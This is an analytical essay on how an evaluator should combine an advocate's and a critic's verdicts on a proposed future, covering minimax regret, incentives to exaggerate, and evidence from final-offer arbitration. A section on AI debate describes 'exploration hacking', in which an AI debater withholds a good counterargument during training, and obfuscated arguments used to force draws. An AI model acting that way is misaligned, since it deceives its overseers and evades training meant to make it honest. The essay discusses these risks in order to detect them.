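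The evaluator can at least try other starting estimates. Moving the estimate to a quarter of the way from L to U changes the robustness of A, C and B to 1.5, 0.61 and 0.14. Moving it to three quarters of the way gives 2.5, 1.6 and 1.1. The ranking is the same each time, so it is fairly safe in this example, at least if half-gaps are the right unit. The absolute numbers are not safe, because B goes from tolerating almost no error to tolerating more than a full half-gap.

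### Minimax regret

Another way to limit the damage from a wrong account is to compare each choice with what would have been best in hindsight. The *regret* of future f in scenario s is the approval of the best available future in that scenario minus the approval of f:

R_s(f) = max_g v_s(g) − v_s(f).

*Minimax regret* selects the future whose largest regret is smallest. To use it with two verdicts, the evaluator can imagine one scenario in which all the damning accounts are right and another in which all the favorable accounts are right. A has the highest approval in the first scenario, at 55, and B has the highest in the second, at 95.

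| Future | Regret if the damning accounts are right | Regret if the favorable accounts are right | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 25 | 50 | 50 |

C wins easily because it is never more than 5 points behind the best choice. Harsanyi's objection to maximin would suggest the same answer.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why energy and flood-defense planners like minimax regret. If a disaster in one scenario makes every option terrible, maximin picks the option that is slightly less terrible there, even if it is much worse in all the other scenarios. Minimax regret gives weight to the scenarios where the choice makes a real difference. In a test with three options, two equally likely scenarios and random costs between 0 and 1, minimax regret led to an average cost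 of 0.329, about 4 percent lower than the 0.343 from minimizing the worst cost.

The rule can be less cautious than it sounds. With only two futures and these two scenarios, it always selects the future with the higher midpoint. For example, it selects B over A because B scores 30 points higher in one scenario and only 15 lower in the other.

### What the two shared scenarios hide

Treating "the damning accounts are right" as a single scenario assumes that they can all be right at once, which is false if, for example, one describes a drought and another a flood in the same valley in the same year.

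Suppose instead that each account can be right or wrong independently of the others. A future's regret is then greatest when its own damning account and its strongest rival's favorable account are both right. A's maximum regret becomes 95 − 55 = 40, C's 95 − 52 = 43, B's 90 − 40 = 50 and D's 95 − 30 = 65, so A now wins narrowly. Each account's verdict is the same as before, so C's earlier easy win came from the assumption about which accounts are right together.

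Anderson and Zachary find the same sensitivity in infrastructure planning. When planners use a minimax rule to choose n continuous quantities, such as the capacities of n power plants, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the solution, however many the planners include. The rule spares them from choosing arbitrary probabilities, but the solution may instead depend on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. To avoid this problem with an advocate and a critic, the evaluator would need separate accounts for each scenario, as with Bewley's order.

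### When a new option changes the winner

Regret compares each option with the best one available, so adding an option can change the choice between the others. Suppose a region must choose between A, with verdicts of 55 and 65, and a solar farm, with verdicts of 30 and 85. The maximum regret is 20 for A and 25 for the solar farm, so A wins. Adding an experimental fusion plant with verdicts of 5 and 100 raises A's maximum regret to 35 but leaves the solar farm's at 25. The solar farm now wins, since the fusion plant's own maximum regret is 50.

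*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) gives a similar example about a delivery, in which the choices include carrying on and checking the goods. If a choice with twice the gains and losses of carrying on is added, minimax expected regret ranks carrying on above checking, because their maximum expected regrets are then 10,000 and 14,999. Maxmin expected utility avoids this problem because each choice's score doesn't depend on the other choices.

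With three or more scenarios, comparing options in pairs by maximum regret can produce a cycle. If x is worth 40, 60 and 80 in three scenarios, y is worth 60, 80 and 40, and z is worth 80, 40 and 60, then x beats y with a maximum regret of 20 against 40, y beats z by the same margin, and so does z against x.

Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker form of stability. Anderson and Zachary describe an axiom from the economist Jörg Stoye: if in every scenario some existing option is at least as good as the new one, adding the new one can't change the decision unless the new one is chosen. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a version of this axiom called "independence of never strictly optimal alternatives". The fusion plant could change the result only because it had the highest favorable verdict. If that verdict had been 80 instead of 100, adding the plant would not have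 changed the result.

This suggests checking whether a future is feasible before listing it, if it would come out best in some scenario. Anderson and Zachary warn that when firms submit the projects, they could game the decision because it depends on which projects are listed. An evaluator who lets describers propose new futures would face the same risk.

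## What each rule rewards the describers for doing

Besides submitting convenient rivals, describers who know how the evaluator will combine the two verdicts can exploit the decision rule by adjusting what they write. Suppose the advocate wants the future approved and the critic wants it rejected, and each can change the verdict on the account they write by working harder on it or by exaggerating.

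### Vetoes, exaggeration and forced deferrals

If the evaluator goes by the damning account alone, the critic can get a future rejected with one account that brings L below the bar. Nothing the advocate writes affects the decision, so the advocate has no reason to look for benefits that the critic left out.

Requiring approval under both accounts keeps the critic's veto and gives the advocate one too. A sincere advocate won't use it, but someone who secretly opposes the dam could volunteer as its advocate and write a weak account. Sincere advocates gain a little when the evaluator compares two futures, because C's high favorable verdict prevents A from ranking above C.

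A weighted average rewards exaggeration on both sides. Each point the critic takes off L lowers the score by α, and each point the advocate adds to U raises it by 1 − α. If α exceeds 1, a higher U lowers the score, so the advocate gains by underselling. With λ = 1, a duller account that lowered C's favorable verdict from 90 to 60 would raise C's score from 33 to 48. Robustness also rewards underselling for any future whose L is above the bar.

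A gate lets either side force a deferral. Suppose a future has verdicts of L = 70 and U = 85, the bar is 50, and the evaluator defers whenever the gap exceeds 30. The critic can't get this future rejected, because the midpoint falls below 50 only if L falls below 15, and by then the gap is over 70. But any L below 55 forces a deferral, which keeps the status quo and may be all the critic wants. An advocate can also save a bad future from rejection by forcing a deferral, as D's advocate could by raising U from 45 to just over 60. The advocate gains less than the critic, since a deferred dam still doesn't get built.

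The better version of the gate compares each verdict with the bar and ignores the size of the gap, so the critic can block approval and the advocate can block rejection. If both describers are skilled, the evaluator will probably defer nearly everything.

Minimax regret can reward describers for writing about a future that has no chance of winning. The solar farm beat A only when the fusion plant was on the list, so the farm's supporters have a reason to write a glowing account of fusion.

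### How far the score moves

A simple model with invented numbers gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose an honest account by either describer would receive a verdict of v, the future's true value. Shifting a verdict by c points carries a penalty of k × c²/2, so doubling the shift quadruples the penalty, which might be hours of work or the risk that somebody notices. Each describer gains one unit for every point that the final score, αL + (1 − α)U, moves in their favor.

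A critic who lowers L by c points gains αc and pays kc²/2. The difference is largest when the gain from one more point, α, equals its cost, kc. The critic therefore shifts L by α/k, and by the same reasoning the advocate shifts U by (1 − α)/k. This gives

error in the score = −α × α/k + (1 − α) × (1 − α)/k = (1 − 2α)/k,

gap = α/k + (1 − α)/k = 1/k.

The table uses k = 0.05 and a future whose true value is 60.

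| Weight on L (α) | L | U | Gap | Final score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 45 | 65 | 20 | 50 | −10 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 3/2 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 20 | −40 |

The gap is 20 in every row, and it would still be 20 if the future were worth 45 or 75. It depends only on how easily the describers can exaggerate, so an evaluator can't use it to gauge uncertainty about the future.

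When α is 1, the favorable verdict U is exactly right, because it has no weight in the decision and the advocate has no reason to exaggerate. But the evaluator can't make use of that accuracy, because the advocate would start exaggerating as soon as U had any weight.

Equal weights work well in the table because the describers are equally good at exaggerating. If the advocate's cost is half the critic's, the advocate shifts U by 40(1 − α) while the critic still shifts L by 20α. At α = 1/2, the score is then 5 points too high. The errors cancel when 20α² = 40(1 − α)², which puts α at about 0.59. The fair weight therefore depends on the describers' relative skill at exaggerating, which an evaluator who has never seen them at work doesn't know.

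### An arbiter who can correct for exaggeration

An evaluator who knew k could undo the distortion at any weight, for instance by adding 20 to every score when α is 1. Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, study an arbiter who can do this. The arbiter sets damages, which the plaintiff wants high and the defendant wants low. Both parties know the correct amount, and misstating it by c costs c²/2, which is the cost above with k = 1. Emons and Fluet give the example of expert witnesses who charge more the further they depart from the truth.

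The model has several equilibria, and Emons and Fluet select the ones with the least falsification. If the arbiter hears only the plaintiff, the plaintiff overstates the amount by 1 and the arbiter subtracts 1. If both parties testify, each has half the influence, so each misstates the amount by only 0.5, in opposite directions, and the arbiter takes the average. The decision is correct either way, but the total cost of falsification is 0.25 with two parties and 0.5 with one. Hearing both is therefore better unless the fixed cost of an extra submission exceeds 0.25.

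The two statements in this model always differ by exactly 1, so the arbiter again learns nothing about the case from the gap. The arbiter would learn from any other gap that someone had departed from the expected behavior.

The arbiter can also reduce falsification by committing to ignore the reports some of the time. If the arbiter reads them with probability 0.5 and otherwise awards the average amount for such cases, the parties misstate the amount by half as much. Decisions made without reading the reports are less accurate, so this makes most sense when the arbiter already has a good idea of the right answer, which is rarely true of an unfamiliar future.

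This approach assumes that the advocate and the critic know the truth and that the evaluator knows what they lose by falsifying it. But neither the advocate nor the critic knows what a dam will be worth in eighty years. The evaluator can roughly judge the describers' skill from their accounts of familiar projects, but that estimate holds only until they improve.

The evaluator also has to commission both accounts. In Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (2009), each party decides whether to testify and pays a fixed cost if it does. In the equilibrium that Emons and Fluet select, the two parties never both testify, and neither testifies when the true amount is close to what the arbiter already expects.

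### When only the bar matters

For a yes-or-no decision, moving the score is worthless unless it crosses the bar. Suppose a rejection is worth 10 units to the critic and k is still 0.05. A shift of 20 points costs 0.05 × 20²/2 = 10, so any larger shift would cost the critic more than the rejection is worth. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, calls the most extreme report a party could make without the cost exceeding the gain its *reach*.

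If the evaluator uses L alone with a bar of 50, the critic will get any future whose true value is between 50 and 70 rejected, and won't exaggerate about better ones. An evaluator who knows this can lower the bar to 30. The critic will then still get a future worth 49 rejected, which takes a shift of just over 19 points, but not one worth 51, which takes more than 21. Every decision is then correct. As before, this only works if the evaluator knows how burdensome exaggeration is for the critic, and now also how much the critic cares about the decision.

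When both accounts count, there may be no plan that either describer can stick to. Suppose the evaluator compares the midpoint with a bar of 50, the future is worth 55, and the advocate and critic find exaggeration equally hard and have equal stakes. If the advocate is honest, the critic can get a rejection by lowering L by just over 10 points. If the advocate expects that and raises U by 10, the critic would have to lower L by more than 20, and gives up. But if the critic gives up, the advocate does better to be honest, which gives the critic a reason to exaggerate again.

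Vaccari analyzes a contest of this kind between two fully informed parties with opposed interests. In some equilibria the decision-maker always chooses correctly, but these depend on strange beliefs about unexpected reports. For instance, when both parties unexpectedly tell the truth, the decision-maker has to suspect that both have departed from their usual behavior and that one did so against its own interest. With more reasonable beliefs, both parties mix truth and exaggeration unpredictably when the case is close, and persuasion sometimes succeeds. Both tell the truth when the case is so clear that changing the decision wouldn't be worth it.

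When the two parties are equally matched, Vaccari's decision-maker follows the more extreme report. If the penalty for lying rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie, as in the illustration above, large lies are also more common than small ones. An evaluator should therefore be most suspicious of dramatic accounts when a future is near the bar.

How much the describers reveal depends on how difficult or risky it is for them to lie. Parties with opposed interests would convey no information if lying took no effort and carried no penalty, and they would tell the whole truth if lying were impossible. Describers who can produce a thousand drafts with almost no effort are close to the first case unless somebody checks their claims.

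### Facts that somebody can check

The ground rules already forbid inaccurate statements, and an evaluator can enforce this for checkable facts, so the describers can only choose which of those facts to leave out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask when competition between such parties brings out everything relevant. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what the parties want may not need competition, because they can infer that a fact a party leaves out is unfavorable to that party. Competition is generally not enough for a decision-maker who lacks that sophistication or knowledge. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication or knowledge.

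In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarize the central condition, which is that some party must want the truth known, whatever it is. An advocate and a critic seem to satisfy this. The advocate wants the evaluator to know about any sound rock under the dam site, and the critic wants the evaluator to know about any fault.

For an omission to be informative, the describers must also have the facts. Suppose the rock is as likely to be sound as not, and an advocate with a survey showing sound rock would always produce it. If the advocate is certain to have a survey, silence means there is a fault. If the chance of a survey is only 60 percent, silence leaves a 29 percent chance that the rock is sound. If the chance of a survey is 10 percent, silence leaves a 47 percent chance, barely below the 50 percent the evaluator started with. For the valley's climate in eighty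 years, both describers can honestly say they don't know, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from what they omit.

In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) consider parties who may be uninformed in this way and can conceal facts but not lie. When messages cost nothing, each party discloses what it would if it were the only one. An opponent changes what a party discloses only when disclosing or concealing has a cost, and the two kinds of cost have opposite effects.

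Suppose the critic has somewhat worrying data about the rock but would have to pay a laboratory to certify them. If the critic keeps quiet, the evaluator will think a little better of the dam than the critic does. But the critic expects the advocate's evidence, or the lack of it, to move the evaluator's opinion toward the critic's own, so the certificate is worth less to the critic than it would be without an advocate. With costs like this, each party discloses less when the other discloses more. Kartik and colleagues show that adding a party can leave the decision-maker worse off, even if the new party opposes the existing one.

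If concealment is costly instead, a party that hides something leaves the decision-maker with too favorable an impression, but expects the opponent's evidence to correct it on average. This makes concealment less attractive, so each party's disclosures encourage the other's, and an extra party always helps the decision-maker. Kartik and colleagues give the example of a $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

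An evaluator could similarly penalize describers for leaving out relevant facts they knew. An auditor can check for these omissions right away, rather than waiting eighty years, by comparing an account with the describer's notes. But a describer who expects an audit may avoid finding out anything inconvenient.

### Who can supply the evidence

Competition can also suppress information if each party can supply only part of it. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two companies that each sell a drug with a 20 percent chance of being highly effective. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half do so only if that drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. Each company decides whether to publish a test of its own drug.

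If neither company publishes, each sells to 25 percent of the customers. If only one publishes, its share falls to 20 percent and its rival's rises to 40, because the test will probably show that its drug is not very effective. If both publish, each gets 34 percent. Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so the public learns nothing. If the two companies colluded, they would publish both tests, because each would get 34 percent instead of 25.

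The problem disappears if each company can also test its rival's drug. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed never to reveal less than collusion only if each party can add, on its own, any information that all of them could supply together. This condition fails if only the dam's builder has the geological records. The evaluator should therefore give both describers the same records and the same right to investigate the dam and its alternatives.

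Several of their other assumptions are hard to meet: the tests are free and public, the parties have no private information when they choose them, and the decision-maker can process everything without effort. A human reader can't, so a critic could hide one important fact among forty trivial ones. A limit on length would help. For far-off futures, the deeper difficulty is that nobody can run the test. Two describers may have equal access to the evidence about the climate in eighty years, but very little of it exists.

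Collecting evidence also takes effort, and Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue for having opposed parties do it. As Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the result, the employer can't observe effort and can base pay only on the final decision. Two advocates with opposed interests then do better than one unbiased investigator, because the employer gets more information or pays less for it. A single investigator is hard to motivate because finding strong evidence on both sides may leave the decision unchanged, just as finding nothing would, so pay based on the decision can't distinguish the two cases.

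This is an argument against giving one of the accounts no weight. With α = 1, the advocate has no reason to exaggerate but also no reason to investigate, so the critic may be the only person who has studied the dam. Putting weight on U encourages both exaggeration and investigation. How the advocate divides the extra effort between evidence and rhetoric depends on whether the evaluator can tell them apart, which gets harder as the future gets more remote.

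An evaluator can learn from experience to tell them apart. In *A Theory of Advocates*, a planner makes a sequence of decisions with advice from a biased advocate and learns each time how accurate the advice was. This reduces the advocate's incentive to distort. With a dam, the evaluator may get the first feedback only after the describers have retired. The evaluator could also ask the describers for short-term predictions, such as next year's rainfall or construction costs, but a describer could make those honestly and still exaggerate the rest.

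### A right of reply

Letting one describer answer the other can discourage exaggeration. Emons and Fluet also consider hearings in which the defendant testifies after hearing the plaintiff, and find an equilibrium in which both tell the truth. If the plaintiff overstated the damages, the defendant would retaliate by understating them. The arbiter would see that the plaintiff's figure was higher than the defendant's, conclude that the plaintiff had exaggerated, and work out the true amount from the defendant's figure. The plaintiff would therefore gain nothing by exaggerating.

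The earlier equilibrium, where each side misstates the amount by 0.5, still exists under the new procedure, and Emons and Fluet admit that it's unclear why the parties would settle on the truthful equilibrium instead. The arbiter also has to know how a defendant would retaliate in each case, which again requires the parties to know the truth. A critic can retaliate against a false claim about the number of villages, but can only answer a claim about the climate in eighty years with another guess.

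Replies can also lead describers to withhold information. Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that when parties speak in turn, all of them may stay quiet, because each expects that revealing something useful would provoke others to reveal something worse. An advocate might leave out the dam's flood protection if mentioning floods would prompt the critic to discuss what happens when dams burst. One way to prevent this is to have both describers submit their accounts before seeing each other's, and then allow replies only to factual claims.

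### When the describers cooperate

If the describers secretly cooperate instead of opposing each other, as assumed so far, they can make the gap whatever they like. A critic who understates B's faults and an advocate who understates its merits could turn its verdicts of 40 and 95 into 60 and 75. The midpoint would still be 67.5, but the gap would fall from 55 to 15, so B would pass a gate of 30. B would also have the highest L of the four futures, and its robustness would rise from 0.64 to 2.3, ahead of A. Under the rule that uses L alone, the critic's cooperation would be enough to put B first.

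*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, an essay about AI systems that debate before a human judge, argues that the best protection is to make the rewards zero-sum, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percent but create a 10 percent chance of confusing the judge. The debater does better to mention the flaw if confusion counts as a draw, but to keep quiet if both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused.

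Penalizing both describers for each forced deferral would give the critic a reason to hide any complicated problem that might lead to one. A bonus for agreement would be worse, since the describers could earn it by agreeing on anything.

Paying each describer according to their own verdict isn't zero-sum either. If the advocate earns a unit for each point of U and the critic earns a unit for each point by which L falls, their combined pay rises with the gap, so both benefit from making the future seem more divisive. In the model with k = 0.05, each would shift their verdict by 20 points whatever the weights. At equal weights, the gap would double to 40 and the describers would spend four times as much on exaggeration, although the score would still be right. Paying both according to the final score avoids this because every point one gains, the other loses.

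Even then, both describers can gain by cooperating, because shifting a verdict takes effort. With equal weights, each puts 2.5 units of effort into shifting a verdict by 10 points, and the two shifts cancel. If they agreed to be honest, they would save that effort, and the evaluator would get the same score with no gap. This kind of cooperation is harmless, but the evaluator sees only a narrow gap, which could equally come from an agreement to hide the fault under the dam.

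Opposed rewards also don't guarantee opposed aims. In the discussion below the essay, a reader objects that two AI systems may learn slightly different goals from the same training and find an outcome that satisfies both. Differences in belief can also lead both sides to favor the same outcome. If your friend thinks something is chocolate and your enemy thinks it is poison, both will encourage you to eat it. An advocate who expects the dam to succeed and a critic who expects it to fail and disgrace the government might both want it approved.

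The essay assumes that the debaters are copies of one model, which would remove most of these cases because copies share beliefs. Copies also start with equal skill, so they suit a rule with equal weights, but they share blind spots. Describers with different backgrounds are less likely to miss the same facts but more likely to differ in skill and belief. Which risk matters more probably depends on whether the evaluator worries more about ignorance or deception.

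A capable AI critic might also hold back without any agreement. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that training through debate had made a system honest. One obstacle is *exploration hacking*, in which a system avoids trying certain successful strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want humans to know about. A zero-sum reward doesn't help if the system deliberately passes it up, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

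An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. In older forms of debate, a dishonest debater can use one to force a draw, much as a describer can force a deferral under a gate. A new form of debate is meant to make this a losing strategy, but the argument that it does so covers only research questions that involve no value judgments, and approving a future nearly always involves one.

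One suggested way to detect exploration hacking is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed, and see whether the fixed debater's results get much worse. An evaluator could do something similar by paying an outside critic to write a second damning account of a few randomly chosen futures. If L falls from 60 to 40, the original critic was either holding back or not very good, and in both cases the evaluator should stop relying on the narrow gap.

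## Evidence from arbitration: averaging two claims or choosing one

Wage arbitration gives both sides similar reasons to exaggerate, and economists have studied it for decades. When a union and an employer can't agree, each submits a claim and an arbitrator imposes a wage. In *conventional arbitration*, the arbitrator may impose any wage, including one between the two claims. If the parties expect the arbitrator to choose a wage midway between the claims, each gains by starting from an extreme position and conceding nothing, which researchers call the chilling effect.

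*Final-offer arbitration*, which Stevens proposed in 1966, is meant to prevent this. The arbitrator must impose one of the two final offers unchanged. According to *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015), Major League Baseball adopted it for salary disputes in 1975, and various American states have used versions of it for workers who may not strike, such as police officers and firefighters.

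An evaluator could copy final-offer arbitration by independently estimating how good a future is and then adopting whichever verdict, L or U, is nearer to that estimate. Suppose the estimate for C is 65. C's damning verdict of 52 is 13 points away and its favorable verdict of 90 is 25 points away, so C scores 52. If the critic had exaggerated and lowered L to 30, the favorable verdict would be nearer and C would score 90. Something like this may have happened to Canada, which lost three corporate tax disputes with the United States between 2010 and 2012 under a final-offer procedure. Trainor reports in *Final-Offer Arbitration* that tax experts from both countries blamed Canada for asking for too much.

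The rule can also lead to a decision that contradicts the evaluator's own estimate. An evaluator who estimates B at 60 would adopt the damning verdict of 40, which is 20 points away, over the favorable verdict of 95, which is 35 points away. B would then miss the bar of 50, although the evaluator's estimate clears it.

### How far apart the claims end up

Choosing the nearer claim discourages exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the describers don't know the evaluator's estimate, but both believe that it follows a distribution with density f, and that it falls below any value x with probability F(x). The evaluator adopts L if the estimate is below the midpoint, m = (L + U)/2, and U if it is above. The expected score is therefore

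L × F(m) + U × [1 − F(m)].

If the critic lowers L by one point, the score drops by one point whenever the evaluator adopts L, which has probability F(m). But the midpoint also drops by half a point. This reduces the chance that the evaluator adopts L by f(m)/2, and adopting U instead raises the score by U − L. The critic stops when the two effects balance:

F(m) = (U − L) × f(m)/2.

The same reasoning for the advocate gives

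1 − F(m) = (U − L) × f(m)/2.

The right-hand sides are the same, so F(m) = 1/2, which means that the midpoint of the two verdicts is the median of the distribution. Putting this back into either equation gives U − L = 1/f(m). For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the density at the median is 1/(σ√(2π)), so

U − L = σ√(2π) ≈ 2.5σ.

If σ is 8 and the median is 60, the critic aims for 50 and the advocate for 70, a gap of 20 points.

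Henry Farber published a model of this kind in 1980. Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, derived the conditions under which such an equilibrium exists and found that the offers are at least two standard deviations apart for most common distributions. They concluded that the procedure may fail to bring the parties together. Rabow (1985), in *Response to "Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration"*, replied that final-offer arbitration is very effective under a different model of how arbitrators decide.

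In the formula, the gap depends only on how unsure the describers are about the evaluator, not on the quality of the future or anyone's uncertainty about it. Describers who have worked with the same evaluator for years might have a σ of 2 and produce a gap of 5, even if nobody knows whether the rain will hold up. With an evaluator they have never met, σ might be 20, and the gap would be 50 even for a public library. An unfamiliar kind of future may make the evaluator harder to predict, so the gap could still reflect the future indirectly. A gate that defers decisions with wide gaps would mostly defer those whose describers don't know the evaluator well.

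Averaging does worse if there is no penalty for exaggeration. In *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants*, Armstrong (2004) considers an arbitrator who averages their own view with the midpoint of the two claims. As long as the claims have any weight, each party gains by making a more extreme claim, so the claims move apart without limit, however much the parties dislike risk. On a scale from 0 to 100, the critic would aim for 0 and the advocate for 100. In the earlier model of averaging, only the penalty for exaggeration kept the gap finite.

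Powers extends the final-offer model to disputes over two issues. Suppose an evaluator scores the dam separately for its effects on the city and on the villages, with σ = 8 for each and a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates. If the evaluator chooses the nearer verdict on each issue separately, the gap is 20 points per issue. If the evaluator must adopt both of one describer's verdicts, Powers's formula gives a gap of about 17 points per issue. Choosing between whole packages therefore makes the offers more moderate in this model, although Stevens had feared it would leave arbitrators with two unworkable extremes.

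In *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, Brams and Merrill (1986) propose a rule that should bring the two claims together. The arbitrator chooses the nearer claim if their own estimate lies between the two, and otherwise imposes that estimate. A critic who lowers L now gains only when the estimate lies between L and the midpoint. If the distribution is symmetric and has a single peak, the probability of this is always smaller than (U − L) × f(m)/2, the expected loss from lowering L. Each side therefore does better to moderate its claim until the two meet at the median.

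### How arbitrators treat extreme claims

Professional arbitrators don't simply average the two sides' offers. For *Arbitrator Decision Making* (1983), Bazerman and Farber sent 25 invented wage disputes to professional arbitrators, 59 of whom decided every case. The cases varied the inflation rate, the company's finances, wages elsewhere and both sides' offers. In real disputes, the offers depend on facts that researchers can't see, so a correlation between offers and awards proves little about how offers affect awards. Bazerman and Farber set the offers themselves, so they could measure that effect directly.

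Both the facts and the offers affected the awards. When the gap between the two offers was average, at 6.75 percentage points, the arbitrators gave the facts a weight of 0.65 and the offers 0.35. When the gap was about 12 points, they gave the facts a weight of over 0.8. When the offers were almost the same, the arbitrators largely ratified them.

Bazerman and Farber use their estimates to show how an extreme claim can backfire. Suppose the arbitrator thinks a 6 percent raise is appropriate and the employer offers 5 percent:

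| Union's claim | Weight on the facts | Award |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 6.7% |
| 15% | 0.78 | 6.9% |
| 20% | 0.89 | 6.7% |

The union gains a little by going from 10 to 15 percent, then loses that gain by going to 20. An evaluator could treat verdicts the same way, relying more on an independent estimate as the gap between them widens. Unlike a gate, this would still lead to a decision. But the arbitrators seem to have given the two offers about equal weight no matter how far apart they were, so under the same rule a critic who exaggerates would unfairly reduce an honest advocate's influence along with their own.

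The arbitrators also disagreed with one another. The standard deviation of their awards was at least 1.1 percentage points in every case and usually much larger. This supports the assumption that the parties can't predict the arbitrator's view. Only about a tenth of the arbitrators who received the cases returned usable answers, and deciding invented cases by mail may differ from hearing real ones.

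### Disputes in the laboratory

Researchers usually compare the two procedures by counting how often the parties fail to agree and need an arbitrator. In *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior* (Kritikos 2005), 150 pairs of students took turns proposing how to divide 259 units of money, worth about 13 euros. The sum shrank by 10 units for each round after the second. Fifty pairs bargained under each of three arrangements. In one, both students got nothing if either broke off the talks. In the other two, either student could call in an arbitrator, a graduate student who read the record of the bargaining and followed conventional rules in one arrangement and final-offer rules in the other.

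Without arbitration, 8 percent of the negotiations ended in a dispute, compared with 34 percent under conventional arbitration and 14 percent under final-offer arbitration.

The awards are better evidence about exaggeration. Kritikos classed the students as ambitious or moderate bargainers according to whether their first claim was above or below the median. Under conventional arbitration, 12 of the 17 disputes paired an ambitious bargainer with a moderate one, and the ambitious one got more than half in 11 of them, with an average award of 151 units. All seven disputes under final-offer arbitration had the same pairing, and the arbitrator chose the moderate bargainer's offer every time. Seven cases are not many, and these arbitrators could use an equal split as an obvious standard of fairness, whereas an evaluator judging a dam has no such standard.

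Other experiments have found the opposite pattern in dispute rates. *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990) found disputes at least as common under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration. In *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, Dickinson (2004) had 48 pairs of students bargain for 20 rounds, five under each of the three arbitration procedures and five without arbitration. Of the three, conventional arbitration led to the fewest disputes and Brams and Merrill's combined rule to the most. The difference between conventional and final-offer arbitration was statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.04) but not in two others (p = 0.13 and 0.24).

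In these two studies, a computer played the arbitrator and drew a fair settlement at random from a fixed distribution. Kritikos objects that the bargainers could not sway such an arbitrator by exaggerating, so they had no reason to try. That seems right to me for conventional arbitration, where the computer ignored the offers.

Dickinson's experiment also allows a check on the 2.5σ result. The computer's distribution had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 60, so the predicted offers under final-offer arbitration were 425 and 575. The actual offers were on average about 2.5 standard deviations apart, as predicted. But they were about equally far apart under all three procedures, although the theory predicted they would meet under the combined rule, so the agreement with the formula may be a coincidence.

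### Why counting disputes says little about exaggeration

A dispute means that at least one party preferred arbitration to the agreement on offer. That preference depends on how costly and risky arbitration is, how well each party expects to do, and how much they exaggerate. Ashenfelter and colleagues found far fewer disputes when a dispute destroyed the whole sum. They also found fewer disputes under conventional arbitration when awards were harder to predict.

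Overconfidence can cause disputes even between moderate parties. *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Bazerman and Farber, 1987) describes an earlier experiment in which negotiators under final-offer arbitration put the chance that the arbitrator would choose their offer at 68 percent on average, although the true average has to be 50 percent. Dickinson reports a similar result from further experiments with a computer arbitrator. The party that wanted a low number expected the arbitrator's view to average 466, and the party that wanted a high number expected 524.

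Overconfidence also doesn't fully explain why parties fail to settle. Bazerman and Farber survey field evidence and report that parties settle more often under final-offer arbitration. But they calculate that conventional arbitration leaves a wider range of settlements that both parties should prefer to an award. If overconfidence were the only cause, parties should settle more often under conventional arbitration.

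The dispute rate can also change without a similar change in claims. In Kritikos's experiment, conventional arbitration more than quadrupled the dispute rate but raised the average opening claim only from about 180 units to 192. An evaluator who wants to know which rule makes describers more honest can learn more from who wins the disputes than from how many there are.

### Less exaggeration, less accurate awards

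Fluet and Gabuthy (2014), in *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, compare the two procedures when the arbitrator has no independent estimate. As in Emons and Fluet's model, the parties are fully informed and the arbitrator can correct for exaggeration, but here one party may find it easier to exaggerate than the other.

Under conventional arbitration, the award is again exactly right. Under final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator can still work out the truth but has to choose one of two false claims. In equilibrium the two claims are equally far from the truth, since a party whose claim was further away would lose and have wasted its effort. The arbitrator therefore picks one at random.

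The table applies their formulas to an advocate and a critic, with the critic's cost parameter at 0.05, as before.

| Advocate's cost of exaggerating | Gap, conventional | Gap, final-offer | Total effort, conventional | Total effort, final-offer | Error, final-offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the critic's | 20 | 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Half the critic's | 28 | 27 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 13 |
| A tenth of the critic's | 63 | 36 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 18 |

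If the describers are equally good at exaggerating, final-offer arbitration saves no effort and makes every score wrong by 10 points. If the advocate is much better at exaggerating, final-offer arbitration considerably reduces the gap and the effort, but the error grows to 18 points. The random choice also favors the weaker exaggerator. In the middle row, the evaluator adopts the critic's verdict two-thirds of the time, so the average score is about 4 points too low.

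Fluet and Gabuthy conclude that conventional arbitration is better if accuracy matters a lot or if the parties are similarly good at exaggerating. Accuracy surely matters for a decision about a dam, but eliminating error through conventional arbitration depends on knowing how hard it is for each side to exaggerate.

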